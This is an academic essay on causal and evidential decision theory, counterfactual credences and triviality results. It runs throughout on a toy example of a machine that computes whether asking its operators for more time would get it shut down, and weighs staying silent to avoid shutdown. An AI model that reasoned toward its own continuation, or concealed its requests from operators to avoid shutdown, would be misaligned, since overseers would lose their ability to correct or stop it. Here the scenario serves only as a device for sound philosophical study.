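The machine can add this proposition to its table as a permanent column. If it finds the schedule empty, conditionalization changes its credence in R □→ S to 0.14 / 0.56 = 0.25. If it learns that it has asked, the credence becomes 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. Both figures are correct, and the machine never has to rewrite the column. No permanent column could give a credence that stays equal to the conditional probability P(S|R) as the machine updates.

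Lewis explained in 1976 why this works. If every world has a single nearest A-world, A □→ B is true at exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is a B-world, and simple imaging adds up the credences of the same worlds. Splitting world 5 gives each part a single nearest world, so the simple method now gives 0.58. Lewis also proved a partial converse. Under some plausible conditions on supposition, a counterfactual's credence can always equal P(B//A) only if each world has a single nearest A-world.

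Such a conditional obeys conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A □→ B or A □→ ¬B is true for any A and B. Without it, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the wrong scores. Suppose the machine leaves world 5 whole and counts both "if I asked, they would shut me down" and "if I asked, they would let me carry on" as false there. Their credences are 0.46 and 0.06, which leaves 0.48 unaccounted for, and asking scores only 0.06 × 160 = 9.6. In Gallow's example, you are offered a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If neither "I would win" nor "I would lose" is true, both outcomes get credence 0. Taking the bet then scores 0, even though you would lose at least $99.

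Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle because of chance. According to Cantwell, he thought that if a coin toss is chancy, "if I flip the coin it will land heads" is simply false before the toss. By the same reasoning, if the operators' reaction to a request is a matter of chance, nothing about a silent machine with an empty schedule could place it in one part of world 5 or the other. Cantwell replies that a guess can turn out to be correct even if it wasn't determinately true when someone made it, and that the only reason not to assert that the coin will land heads is that nobody could know it in advance.

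In world 2 the machine asks and the operators shut it down, although the chance was only 0.25. Strong centering makes R □→ S true there, because it makes A □→ B true whenever A and B are both true. Weak centering requires only that a world be among the nearest to itself, so worlds 2 and 3 could tie for nearest. If R □→ S requires S to hold in all the nearest worlds, it would then be false in both.

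Schwarz thinks one can accept basic facts about what would have happened, in addition to all the ordinary facts. He is troubled by how credences in these facts connect to everything else. Logic allows the machine to divide its credence in world 5 equally between that world's two parts. Yet if the machine knows that the chance of shutdown would be 0.25, any ratio except one to three seems irrational. Schwarz concludes that beliefs about ordinary matters strongly constrain beliefs about what would have happened, "but we do not know how".

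Lewis avoided splitting world 5 by putting the chance inside the counterfactual. "If I asked, the chance of shutdown would be 0.25" is true throughout world 5, and averaging over such counterfactuals gives 0.58 again. But Cantwell objects that this requires the chance to be the same in all the nearest worlds. If it were 0.4 in one and 0.5 in another, neither counterfactual about chance would be true, and some credence would again be missing. Lewis accepted the assumption "not without misgivings". According to Gallow, Joyce and the philosopher Howard Sobel avoid relying on it by treating imaging as basic. Their approach is safer but gives less guidance on how to divide the credence.

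### Structural causal models

A structural causal model represents a situation by variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Background variables have no equations, and the agent assigns probabilities to their values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop these models. A small one for the machine has three background variables:

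- T: the machine has a tendency to ask.
- K: its shutdown is on the schedule.
- H: the operators take a hard line, so that they would shut down even an unscheduled machine for asking.

It also has two equations:

R = T

S = K or (R and H)

The equations work in one direction only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. H has probability 0.25 and is independent of the rest. T and K are correlated because the evening test detects the machine's tendency, and the table of worlds gives their joint probabilities.

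Intervening on R means deleting its equation and setting R to true, with everything else unchanged. The machine's tendency no longer matters, and the remaining equation becomes S = K or H. The probability of shutdown is therefore 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.58.

Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that this agreement with imaging holds for every model without causal loops. Each setting of the background variables determines one world before the intervention and one after it, and the intervention moves the credence from the first to the second. In the machine's model, H divides world 5 into its two parts. If the operators already have a policy on requests, H describes something real and the division is unproblematic. If they would decide only after receiving a request, and by chance, H is a calculating device and Lewis's objection applies to it too.

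Huber also proves that the result equals an ordinary conditional probability if one conditions on both R and the claim that everything is as it would be if an intervention had made R true. He takes this to show that one form of causal decision theory is evidential decision theory for agents who take all their evidence into account, including the fact that they brought the act about themselves. For example, the fact that I asked is evidence about the schedule, but not when combined with the fact that I would have asked whatever my tendency was.

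An agent can also use a structural model to reason about acts it didn't take. Suppose the machine has stayed silent and wonders whether the operators would have shut it down if it had asked. The calculation has three steps.

1. *Update on the evidence.* Silence shows that T is false. The credence in K falls from 0.44 to 0.20, and the credence in H stays at 0.25.
2. *Intervene.* Replace R = T with "R is true", and leave the new credences in K and H as they are.
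3. *Predict.* The probability that K or H is true is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40.

P(S|R) is undefined for a machine that is certain it stayed silent, but the causal question of how likely S would have been if it had asked still has an answer. That answer is 0.40, lower than the 0.58 it gave before acting, because silence is a good sign about the schedule. The earlier figure averages the machine's answers after asking (0.85) and after staying silent (0.40), weighted by the probability of each act, so 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.58.

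The same steps work for other evidence. If the silent machine also sees that it is still running, the schedule must have been empty, and the probability that the operators would have shut it down had it asked is 0.25. If instead the machine asked and the operators shut it down, the credence in K is 0.32 / 0.34, so the probability that they would have shut it down even if it had stayed silent is 0.94.

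These calculations concern whether shutdown depends on the request, which isn't quite the same as whether the request causes shutdown. Kment gives an example with two buttons, yours and Mary's. Whoever presses first causes the world to improve, and you are certain that Mary will press hers if you don't press yours. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it because the world will improve either way.

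### Choosing a model and an intervention

The machine's credences in the five worlds don't determine which causal model is right. Suppose the operators wrote the schedule after the machine's decision and based it on whether the machine had asked. The five credences could be the same, but intervening on R would then change K. P(S//R) would be 0.85, and the causal scores would be 24 and 80.

A machine that was unsure about the timing could average the two models. If its credence in the later schedule is p, asking scores 67.2 − 43.2p and silence scores 56 + 24p. Silence is better if p is above one sixth, so a fairly small doubt about the causal order is enough to reverse the recommendation. Making the five credences more precise would not remove that doubt. Huber mentions a proposal to assign credences to causal models in this way, but notes that its recommendations depend on how the agent divides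 the possible states of the world. He suggests letting each possible world have its own causal laws.

Another difficulty is that many "if" clauses don't specify an intervention. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, quotes Albert Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. One could stop Einstein being a physicist by making him a barber or an electrician, or by leaving him unemployed. The linguists and philosophers Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion proposed that such a conditional is true only if its conclusion holds however one makes the "if" clause true. Lassiter thinks this is too strict. If the ten riflemen in a firing squad had not all fired, the prisoner would still have died, even though "not all fired" covers the case where none did.

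He proposes weighting each intervention by its probability, given the facts that the "if" clause leaves undisturbed. It is very unlikely that ten rifles would all jam independently, so that possibility counts for little. If F* stands for the undisturbed facts, the weight of the intervention that makes X true is

W(X) = P(X|F*) / (sum of P(X′|F*) over all the candidate interventions X′)

The machine's request is similarly unspecific. Suppose that, with an empty schedule, the operators would shut it down with probability 0.10 if it requested an hour and 0.70 if it requested a week. If the machine is three times as likely to request an hour as a week, the weighted average is the familiar 0.25. That is a reasonable figure for someone wondering what would have happened if the machine had asked. But the weights depend on how likely the machine is to make each request, and the machine is still choosing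 between them. If the extra time is worth the same in both cases, requesting an hour scores about 81 and requesting a week about 27. The score of 67.2 for "asking" averages a good option and a bad one, so a deliberating machine should evaluate them separately.

### Acts that the past determines

An intervention changes an act while leaving its earlier causes alone. If the past and the laws of nature together determine that the machine stays silent, no possible world with the same past and laws contains a request. Supposing a request therefore means supposing a different past or different laws. Lewis kept the past and allowed a "small miracle", a minor violation of the actual laws just before the act. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ slightly, all the way back.

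Ahmed poses a problem for Lewis's choice with a bet on D, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that your arm stays down. If supposing an act leaves yesterday unchanged, D has the same probability whichever act you suppose. Causal decision theory therefore ranks raising your arm $9 above keeping it down, although you are certain to lose the bet if you raise it.

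Keeping the laws and changing the past gives the right answer here, but Kment constructs a bet for which this approach fails too. The payoffs are the same, but the proposition is now that the laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's actual state would together guarantee that your arm stays down. Under this approach, supposing an act leaves the laws unchanged, so raising your arm again comes out $9 ahead.

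In another of Ahmed's cases, you choose whether to assert or deny a deterministic law, L, and you are rewarded for telling the truth. You are almost certain that L is true, so you should surely assert it. But if L is true and you are going to assert it, then on Lewis's account the nearest world where you deny L has the same past and therefore breaks L, so your denial is true there. Kment shows that denying L never scores lower than asserting it, however confident you are of L.

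Kment argues that an agent should hold fixed every fact it is certain its decision doesn't affect. In the arm case, one such fact is that raising your arm is incompatible with D, given the laws, and the usual counterfactuals don't hold this fixed. Holding such facts fixed leads to his weighted average of evidential and causal scores.

If the machine's five credences are the same whether or not unaffected facts determine its act, the average works out as in the case of the uncertain schedule. Silence is then better if the machine's credence that unaffected facts determine its act is above one sixth. A program running on reliable hardware has more reason than most agents to think that earlier facts settle what it will do, so silence could easily be right on Kment's theory.

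Some causal decision theorists resist this conclusion. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers a related dilemma from Ahmed and Adam Elga by emphasizing the role of laws as predictors. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers an oracle whose knowledge comes from the future. Santa has wrapped a toy for one child and coal for the other, and the oracle says that the gift you will put a sticker on contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be excellent news, but Gallow thinks it would achieve nothing, because supposing a different choice means supposing that the choice doesn't depend on its past causes. Under that supposition, the gifts stay as Santa wrapped them, and the oracle's statement may turn out false.

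*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea of a small miracle precise without using interventions. In its semantics, each possible state has two parts, a list of facts and a set of causal rules. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A small miracle is a minimal change to the rules. The paper proves that this is enough to define actual causation in the sense of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose own definition relies on interventions.

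The resulting counterfactuals are weaker than one might expect. Suppose that pressing a certain key in a video game makes a character jump, but nobody is pressing it. On this semantics, the character might jump if someone pressed the key, but it doesn't follow that it would. A state where the key is down and the character jumps keeps the rule but changes two facts, while a state where the key is down and nothing happens changes only one fact but breaks the rule. Neither is closer to the actual state, so both count. Strong centering also fails, because a state with all the actual facts and an extra causal rule is as close to the actual state as the actual state is to itself. To conclude that the character would jump, one has to suppose both that someone presses the key and that the rule still holds. Intervening on a structural model keeps the other rules in place automatically, but on this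 approach the machine would have to include them in what it supposes.

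## Triviality results for counterfactuals

By splitting world 5 in two, the machine can keep its credence in "if I asked, they would shut me down" equal to P(S//R), whatever it learns. Schwarz calls the general claim the Subjunctive Equation:

P(A □→ B) = P(B//A), for every rational credence function.

Lewis's proof doesn't refute this thesis, even though it looks just like Stalnaker's Thesis with "would" in place of "will". The proof relies on two facts about conditional probability: anyone certain of B is also certain of B given A, and anyone certain that B is false gives B no credence given A. Neither holds for subjunctive supposition. If the machine learns ¬S, that the operators will not shut it down, P(S|R) falls to 0, but P(S//R), calculated by imaging, falls only to 0.12 / 0.54, or about 0.22. If it learns S instead, its credence that they would shut it down even if it stayed silent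 rises to 0.44 / 0.46, or about 0.96. It doesn't reach 1 because in world 2 the request leads to the shutdown.

With these figures, the law of total probability has no absurd consequence. The machine's credence in R □→ S is 1 after learning S and about 0.22 after learning ¬S, and the weighted average is the familiar 0.58:

P(R □→ S) = 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × (0.12 / 0.54) = 0.58

Dorothy Edgington had long suggested that some version of Lewis's argument would apply to counterfactuals, but nobody worked one out until around 2010, when R. A. Briggs, Robert Williams and Hannes Leitgeb did so independently. Each had to add a premise about subjunctive supposition. Schwarz points out that a fully general refutation of the Equation would also have to prove or assume that simple imaging is wrong, since the Equation holds wherever every world has a single nearest A-world.

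### An argument from chance

*Counterfactual Triviality* (Williams 2012) links credence in a counterfactual to the expected chance of its consequent given its antecedent. *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models* (Wu 2022) sets out the argument as four premises, which are easiest to state for an agent that knows the chance function, Ch.

- *The Subjunctive Equation.* P(A □→ C) = P(C//A).
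- *Conditional chance.* P(C//A) = Ch(C|A).
- *The Principal Principle.* P(X) = Ch(X) for any proposition X, including A □→ C. Lewis proposed this in 1980 for agents without "inadmissible" evidence, which is roughly evidence about how a chance process turns out. Someone who hears from a reliable prophet that a die will land on three should not keep a credence of 1/6.
- *Closure.* Conditionalizing a possible chance function on any proposition gives another possible chance function.

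Lewis's proof then works for chances.

1. Ch(A □→ C) = Ch(C|A). The first three premises connect the two sides through the agent's credences.
2. Ch(A □→ C) = Ch(A □→ C|C) × Ch(C) + Ch(A □→ C|¬C) × Ch(¬C), by the law of total probability.
3. Ch(A □→ C|C) = 1. By Closure, conditionalizing on C gives a possible chance function, so line 1 applies to it, and it gives C a probability of 1 on any condition.
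4. Ch(A □→ C|¬C) = 0, by the same reasoning.
5. Ch(A □→ C) = Ch(C).

Suppose the machine knows that its schedule is empty, and that the chances match its credences. The chance that it asks is then 0.08 / 0.56, or 1/7, and the chance of shutdown if it asks is 0.25. The overall chance of shutdown is 1/28, or about 0.036. By line 5, the chance that they would shut it down if it asked must also be 0.036, but by line 1 it is 0.25.

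Wu replies that two of the premises concern different counterfactuals. On this view, the Subjunctive Equation covers counterfactuals about a past event that didn't happen, and one calculates their probability by updating on what did happen, intervening and predicting. The conditional-chance premise comes from causal decision theory, where an agent considers the future effects of an act and only needs to intervene. The results can differ. For example, a driver avoids the freeway at a fork and later concludes from the journey that the freeway would have been quicker, although the driver didn't estimate this at the fork. If P(C//A) stands for different things in the two premises, one can't combine them to get line 1.

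This reply seems too quick. The machine's forward-looking figure is 0.58 and its backward-looking figure after staying silent is 0.40, but it has more evidence by then. At either time, its credence in the counterfactual equals its credence under the supposition, as the Equation requires. In a footnote, Wu accepts the philosopher Jiji Zhang's point that the reply fails if Williams means only forward-looking counterfactuals, and those are the ones a deliberating agent needs. Wu's distinction is more useful for explaining what goes wrong in line 4. There the chance function already includes the information that the machine survives, so the appropriate calculation is backward-looking and gives 0.22 rather than the proof's 0.

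Moss (2013), in *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, reaches a similar diagnosis by asking why credences in counterfactuals should match expected conditional chances in the first place. Moss derives the match as follows, writing E for the agent's expected value:

P(A □→ C) = E[Ch(A □→ C)] = E[Ch(A □→ C|A)] = E[Ch(C|A)]

The first equality is a generalized Principal Principle. The last uses centering, the principle that A □→ C is true in an A-world exactly when C is. The middle one depends on what Moss calls Independence, the premise that the chance of the counterfactual is the same whether or not A is true. For instance, flipping a coin doesn't normally change the chance that it would land heads if flipped.

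Independence holds for the machine too. Although asking is evidence about the schedule, the chance of R □→ S is 1 if the shutdown is on the schedule and 0.25 if it isn't, and conditionalizing on R changes neither figure. But the match fails after conditionalizing on ¬S. With an empty schedule, the chance of R □→ S becomes 0.22, while its chance given R becomes 0. Moss gives the example of a fair coin that someone has an even chance of flipping. Conditional on its not landing heads, the coin is certain to land tails if it is flipped, but if nobody flips it, there is still an even chance that it would have landed heads. No ordinary coin behaves like that, and Moss sees no reason to expect credences to match conditional chances in such a case. The premises can therefore support the match for ordinary coins and plates without supporting lines 3 and 4 of Williams's proof.

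Ch(C|A) may be undefined if A has no chance of happening, which is a difficulty for Moss because hardly anyone is certain that an act isn't already ruled out. Suppose an agent has credence 0.05 that it's already settled that it won't flip a fair coin. Moss suggests that its remaining 0.95 credence still limits its credence that the coin would land heads if flipped to between 0.475 and 0.525.

### Evidence about the outcome

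Leitgeb's result also applies the expected-chance account, but to an agent that is certain which world is actual. Suppose the machine is certain that it is in world 2, where the schedule is empty, it asks, and the operators shut it down. R □→ S is either true or false there, so the machine's credence in it must be 1 or 0. But the expected chance of shutdown given a request is 0.25. So the Subjunctive Equation and the expected-chance account can't both hold for such agents unless every relevant conditional chance is 0 or 1.

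Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, concludes that people have two degrees of belief in a counterfactual A □→ B. The first is their credence in B under the supposition of A, and the second is their credence that the counterfactual is true, where it is true if the chance of B given A is very high. For the machine, the first would be 0.58 and the second 0.44, because the chance of shutdown given a request is very high only when the shutdown is on the schedule. Leitgeb thinks the two are always equal in a deterministic world, and that their difference doesn't normally affect what people can assert.

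Moss's evidence from ordinary speech is a problem for this truth condition. If a coin lands heads three times out of four, "probably, it would land heads if I flipped it" sounds right, and "it's not the case that it would land heads if I flipped it" sounds wrong. A chance of 0.75 presumably isn't very high, so the second sentence is true on Leitgeb's account. He could use the credence under the supposition to explain why the first sounds right, but he would still have to explain why the second sounds wrong.

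Schwarz blames Leitgeb's result on the expected-chance account, and argues that the account fails for agents with inadmissible evidence even when they know the chances. In one of his examples, a cat has spent the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, but the cat emerges unharmed. The chance of surviving in room 2 was only 0.02, but Schwarz thinks the probability that the cat survived, on the supposition that it stayed in room 2, should be much higher. The cat may well have been in that room, and if it was, no fatal dose occurred there. He concludes that the expected-chance account needs to be restricted to agents without such evidence, which excludes anyone who knows exactly which world is actual.

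Briggs's 2017 proof assumes instead that the formula for dependency hypotheses holds for every rational credence function. As Schwarz reconstructs it, the proof starts with an agent that is certain of one hypothesis, such as a machine that knows its schedule is empty. With only one hypothesis, P(S//R) equals P(S|R), so the Subjunctive Equation becomes Stalnaker's Thesis and Lewis's original proof applies. The machine's credence in R □→ S must then equal its credence in S. If the machine knows that the shutdown is on the schedule, both credences are 1. Averaging over the schedules gives P(R □→ S) = P(S), so 0.58 would have to equal 0.46.

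The dependency formula again fails after the machine learns ¬S, because it then treats asking as safe. Schwarz considers repairing the formula by using the conditional probabilities an agent had before gathering any evidence, but this brings back the wrong answer about the cat. Imaging does not solve the problem by itself either. When chance leaves several nearest worlds, the credence has to be divided between them, and dividing it by chance or by prior probability leads to the same mistake. Schwarz therefore concludes from Briggs's result that dependency hypotheses need a restriction too, and that it is hard to find a formula that works without one.

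Schwarz diagnoses Williams's argument differently. He uses similar reasoning to refute the view that A □→ B is true exactly when the chance of B given A is 1. But the refutation would still go through if we defined a conditional to mean that. Since a definition can't be false, the fault must lie in the assumptions about chance. He finds that the Principal Principle conflicts with Closure. According to the Principle, each possible chance function gives probability 1 to the claim that it is the chance function. Conditionalizing never lowers a probability of 1, so the new chance function would still give probability 1 to the claim that the old one is the chance function.

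Schwarz would replace the Principal Principle with the New Principle, which Lewis and the philosopher Ned Hall proposed in 1994. It says that an agent whose only evidence is that Ch is the chance function should set its credence in X to Ch(X|Ch is the chance function). This change blocks Williams's proof. In conversation, Williams suggested keeping the original principle and letting only the chances of ordinary events change by conditionalization, not the chances of claims about chance. Schwarz answers that a defender of the Equation could then exempt the chances of counterfactuals as well. Williams himself argues in *Tenable conditionals* that there are principled ways to resist triviality results of this kind.

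### "Would" and "might"

Restricting the role of chance doesn't answer Santorio's proof in *General Triviality for Counterfactuals*, because the proof makes no assumption about how to calculate P(B//A). Wu accepts that distinguishing looking forward from looking back doesn't answer it either. Santorio compares "if A, it would be that B" with "if A, it might be that B", written A ◇→ B. His proof uses six premises.

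- *Nonzero.* If A ◇→ B has positive credence, then A □→ B has positive credence given A ◇→ B.
- *Upper Bound.* An agent certain that A ◇→ ¬B is false is certain that A □→ B is true.
- *Non-contradiction.* If A is possible, A □→ B and A □→ ¬B can't both be true.
- *Closure.* Conditionalizing a rational credence function gives a rational credence function.
- *Additivity.* P(B//A) + P(¬B//A) = 1.
- *The Subjunctive Equation.*

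The proof has three steps.

1. *A □→ ¬B and A ◇→ B are incompatible.* Suppose a rational agent gave positive credence to their both being true, and then learned A □→ ¬B. It would still give A ◇→ B positive credence, so by Nonzero it would give A □→ B some credence too. But by Non-contradiction that credence must be 0.
2. *P(A □→ ¬B) = 1 − P(A ◇→ B).* By step 1, all the credence in A □→ ¬B lies where A ◇→ B is false. By Upper Bound, an agent that learned that A ◇→ B is false would be certain of A □→ ¬B. The two claims therefore have the same credence.
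3. *P(A □→ B) = P(A ◇→ B).* Additivity and the Subjunctive Equation give P(A □→ B) + P(A □→ ¬B) = 1. Replacing the second term with 1 − P(A ◇→ B) gives the result.

The machine is certain that if it asked, they might shut it down, since the chance of shutdown is 0.25 even with an empty schedule. Its credence that they would shut it down if it asked is 0.58, but Santorio's conclusion requires that credence to be 1.

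| World | Credence | They would shut it down | They might shut it down | Credence after learning that they would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | true | true | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | true | true | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | false | true | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.12 | true | true | 0 |
| 5, first part | 0.12 | true | true | 0 |
| 5, second part | 0.36 | false | true | 0.86 |

If "might" means that there is some chance just before the act, five of the premises hold in this table but Nonzero fails. Nonzero seems to hold at first, because the machine's credence in R □→ S given R ◇→ S is 0.58. But suppose the machine learns that they would not shut it down if it asked (R □→ ¬S). Only world 3 and the second part of world 5 remain. "They might" is true in both, so the machine's credence in it is still 1, but its credence in "they would" is now 0. Step 1 of the proof fails for the same reason, since "they would not"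 and "they might" are both true in worlds with a total credence of 0.42.

Santorio defends Nonzero with the example of a coin that Sarah never tossed. It seems irrational to be certain that the coin might have landed tails if she had tossed it, yet give no credence to the claim that it would have. He allows for exceptions, such as picking exactly 0.5 at random from the real numbers between 0 and 1, but the proof needs only ordinary coins. He also considers the objection that "might have" is ambiguous. "Frida might have been at the party" can mean that for all we know she was there, or that it was once possible for her to be there. He replies that if Nonzero were true only on the first reading, we should be able to hear another reading of the coin sentences on which it fails, and he says there isn't one.

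The coin is a favourable case for him, though, because nobody knows how it would have landed. A machine that asks, and finds that the operators let it carry on, learns that it is in world 3. It can truly say "they might have shut me down", but it should give no credence to the claim that they would shut it down if it asked, since it did ask and they didn't. So Nonzero does seem to fail on one reading, and the evidence that makes it fail is quite ordinary. A machine that stays silent can't easily get such evidence. If it discovered that the operators had already decided to grant any request, the chance of shutdown would have been 0, and "they might have shut me down" would be false too. It would need something like an oracle to tell it how a chance process that never took place would have turned out. This may be why Nonzero looks so secure in Sarah's case.

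We could explain Santorio's example equally well with a weaker principle that applies Nonzero only to agents with no evidence about how things would have turned out. The agent in step 1 has just learned A □→ ¬B, so the weaker principle doesn't apply to it. But anyone who adopts the weaker principle has to accept sentences like "they would have let me carry on, but they might have shut me down", which can sound contradictory.

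Another option is to say that "might" always concerns what the speaker's information leaves open. Once the machine learned that they would not shut it down, "they might" would become false and Nonzero would still hold. But then "might" would express something different after each discovery, so conditionalization wouldn't be the right rule for updating beliefs in "might" claims. Stalnaker once defended such a view of "might" counterfactuals, but Santorio considers the view outdated.

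Santorio thinks the alternatives to restricting Nonzero are all worse than they look. Lewis's semantics rejects Nonzero, but it makes "would" false whenever "might not" is true, which leads to the same collapse in fewer steps if one also accepts the Subjunctive Equation. Giving up the Equation means denying that one's credence about how an untossed coin would have landed should match one's credence on the supposition that it had been tossed. Nor can one keep the Equation just for simple cases, because the proof applies to each pair of conditionals, A □→ B and A □→ ¬B, separately. Restricting Nonzero therefore seems the least bad option.

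### Causal knowledge in planning

Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, draws a much broader conclusion from the difficulties with conditionals. He argues that decision theory has no acceptable way to represent an agent's beliefs about the effects of its acts, and that designers of planning systems should look for another approach.

Shaffer's main example comes from Leonard Savage. You are making an omelette with five good eggs already in the bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. In his table of outcomes, Savage assumes that you know what a rotten egg does to an omelette. Shaffer imagines a world where a rotten egg improves the omelette and a sixth good one ruins it. With the values Shaffer assigns, using the saucer is as good as either alternative under the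 ordinary laws of nature and the worst choice under the strange ones. An agent that doesn't know which laws hold needs probabilities for claims like "if I broke the egg into the bowl and it were rotten, I would lose the omelette".

Shaffer rejects each of the available ways of supplying them. Lewis's triviality results rule out conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper's theory relies on conditional excluded middle, which Shaffer thinks has clear counterexamples. It seems wrong to say that if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been Italian, and equally wrong to say that they would not have been. He argues that imaging leads to a regress, because the agent has to know what it would believe if it were certain of A, which is another counterfactual. As Shaffer describes it, a theory by Vann McGee gives no probabilities to nested conditionals, which planning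 systems need for sequences of acts. Levi and others treat conditionals as policies for changing one's beliefs, and a policy has no probability of being true.

The regress argument rests on a mistake about what imaging requires. To calculate P(S//R), the machine moves probability between rows of its table. It doesn't have to predict its own future beliefs to do this, just as it doesn't when it divides 0.34 by 0.40 to get P(S|R). Shaffer is right, however, that imaging alone doesn't determine where the probability should go.

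The example of Bizet and Verdi also matters less in planning than in semantics. Its "if" clause leaves open which composer's nationality would have been different, whereas a planner can describe its options in more detail. More importantly, decision theory doesn't need counterfactuals to have probabilities of truth, because the dependency formula yields the machine's causal scores without them. Shaffer dismisses Lewis's 1981 theory because he takes it to depend on imaging, but one can apply this formula without mentioning nearest worlds. The formula can also include uncertainty about causal laws. Savage suggested treating the effect of a rotten egg as part of the unknown state of the world, which increases the number of states from two to four.

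Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, likewise make counterfactual supposition central to causal decision theory, with conditional chance as its norm. If supposition is more basic than conditional sentences, then a triviality result about those sentences doesn't affect the theory's scores, even if it shows that credences in the sentences can't match the suppositional ones.

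Shaffer's complaint is stronger for agents with evidence about how their acts will turn out. Lewis thought that cases where an agent may have such foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". The machine would face such a case if it learned, before deciding whether to ask, that it was going to survive. The causal methods would then disagree about the risk of asking.

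## What happens when the agent takes its own act as given

A machine can nearly always foresee that once it has asked for more time, it will know that it has asked, though it will seldom know in advance whether it will survive. Once it has asked, its credence in "if I asked, they would shut me down" will rise from 0.58 to 0.85. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that an agent should already use the later figure, 0.85, while deliberating. If he is right, causal decision theorists are correct that counterfactuals matter for choice, but they use the wrong credences in them.

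### Egan's argument from anticipation

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, presents Egan's reasoning in roughly these steps.

1. An agent should evaluate an act A by its credences in counterfactuals of the form A □→ B.
2. An agent that does A will know that it has, and should conditionalize on this. Its credence in A □→ B will then be what P(A □→ B|A) is now.
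3. An agent that expects to gain information should regard its future credences as better informed than its present ones.
4. It should therefore evaluate A by P(A □→ B|A), not by P(A □→ B).

Egan's main example is Murder Lesion, the case that Joyce put into numbers. In it, a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. In Fusco's version, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator called Alfred. She doubts that she will shoot, so she doubts that she has the lesion, and she is fairly confident that she would hit him if she shot. With Joyce's figures, her credence that she would hit him if she shot is 0.70, but only 0.25 conditional on her shooting. Shooting therefore scores 4 by the usual causal formula and −5 by Egan's, while not shooting scores 0.

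In Death in Damascus, too, each choice looks wrong once the man has made it. In Gibbard and Harper's version, he flees to Aleppo and learns that Death had always expected to find him there. Suppose that before he chooses, he is certain that Death's book names the city where he will be, and 70 per cent sure that this is Damascus. His credence that he would live is therefore 0.70 if he went to Aleppo and 0.30 if he stayed in Damascus. On causal theory, he should go. But given that he goes, his credence that going would save him is 0, and given that he stays, his credence that staying would save him is also 0. Egan's formula therefore gives both cities the same score, that of certain death.

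Egan accepted that taking both boxes is right in Newcomb's problem. He wanted a theory that gives this answer and also implies that Mary should not shoot, but it is doubtful that his formula can do both.

### The collapse lemma

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, had already proved the result that causes the difficulty. The result relies on strong centering, which makes A □→ B true in an A-world exactly when B is true there.

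1. P(A □→ B|A) = P((A □→ B) and A) / P(A), by the definition of conditional probability.
2. This equals P(B and A) / P(A), by strong centering.
3. So P(A □→ B|A) = P(B|A).

The machine's credence in R □→ S rises from 0.58 to 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 given R, and its credence that silence would lead to shutdown falls from 0.44 to 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 given silence. The score for asking therefore drops from its causal value of 67.2 to 24, while the score for silence rises from 56 to 80. These are the same as the evidential scores, so under Egan's formula the machine should stay silent and the player in Newcomb's problem should take one box.

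Gibbard and Harper derived strong centering from conditional excluded middle and the rule that A and A □→ B together imply B. Fusco points out that the lemma needs only strong centering, so rejecting conditional excluded middle doesn't block it. Rejecting strong centering does block it, but the scores are then wrong in a different way. If worlds 2 and 3 tie for nearest to each other, neither "they would shut me down" nor "they would let me carry on" is true in either of them. Given that the machine asks, these counterfactuals have credences of 0.80 and 0, which sum to 0.80 instead of 1, and asking scores 0.

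Lewis's counterfactuals about chance avoid that problem, because the chance of shutdown given a request is 0.25 in both worlds. Fusco proves that the collapse happens here too. Instead of conditional excluded middle, this version assumes that for any possible chance function, the act would bring about either that function or a different one. This is more plausible than the original principle, because two chance functions can't both be the true one. If c stands for a possible chance of B, then

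sum over c of c × P(A □→ the chance of B is c | A) = sum over c of c × P(the chance of B is c | A) = P(B|A)

The first equality uses strong centering again, and the second assumes that credences match expected chances. Given that the machine asks, it has credence 0.80 that the chance of shutdown is 1 and 0.20 that it is 0.25, so the expected chance of shutdown is again 0.85. Fusco notes that the proof treats chances as facts about individual worlds, as Lewis did.

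The collapse needn't trouble Edgington, who thinks the conditional probability is the one that matters. She doesn't treat conditionals as propositions, so on her view there is no proposition whose credence could have stayed at 0.58. But a causal decision theorist who adopts this view still needs a way to separate the request's effect from what it reveals about the schedule. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, holds that a conditional form of causal theory is no real alternative to the evidential one.

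### Resisting anticipation

Fusco suggests two responses for causal theorists. One is to accept the lemma and conclude that Egan's argument is the evidential argument in different words. Of the three quantities P(B|A), P(A □→ B) and P(A □→ B|A), the first and third are equal, so any good reason not to use P(B|A) in Newcomb's problem is also a reason not to use P(A □→ B|A) in Egan's cases. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, likewise argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute causal theory, Egan's cases don't either.

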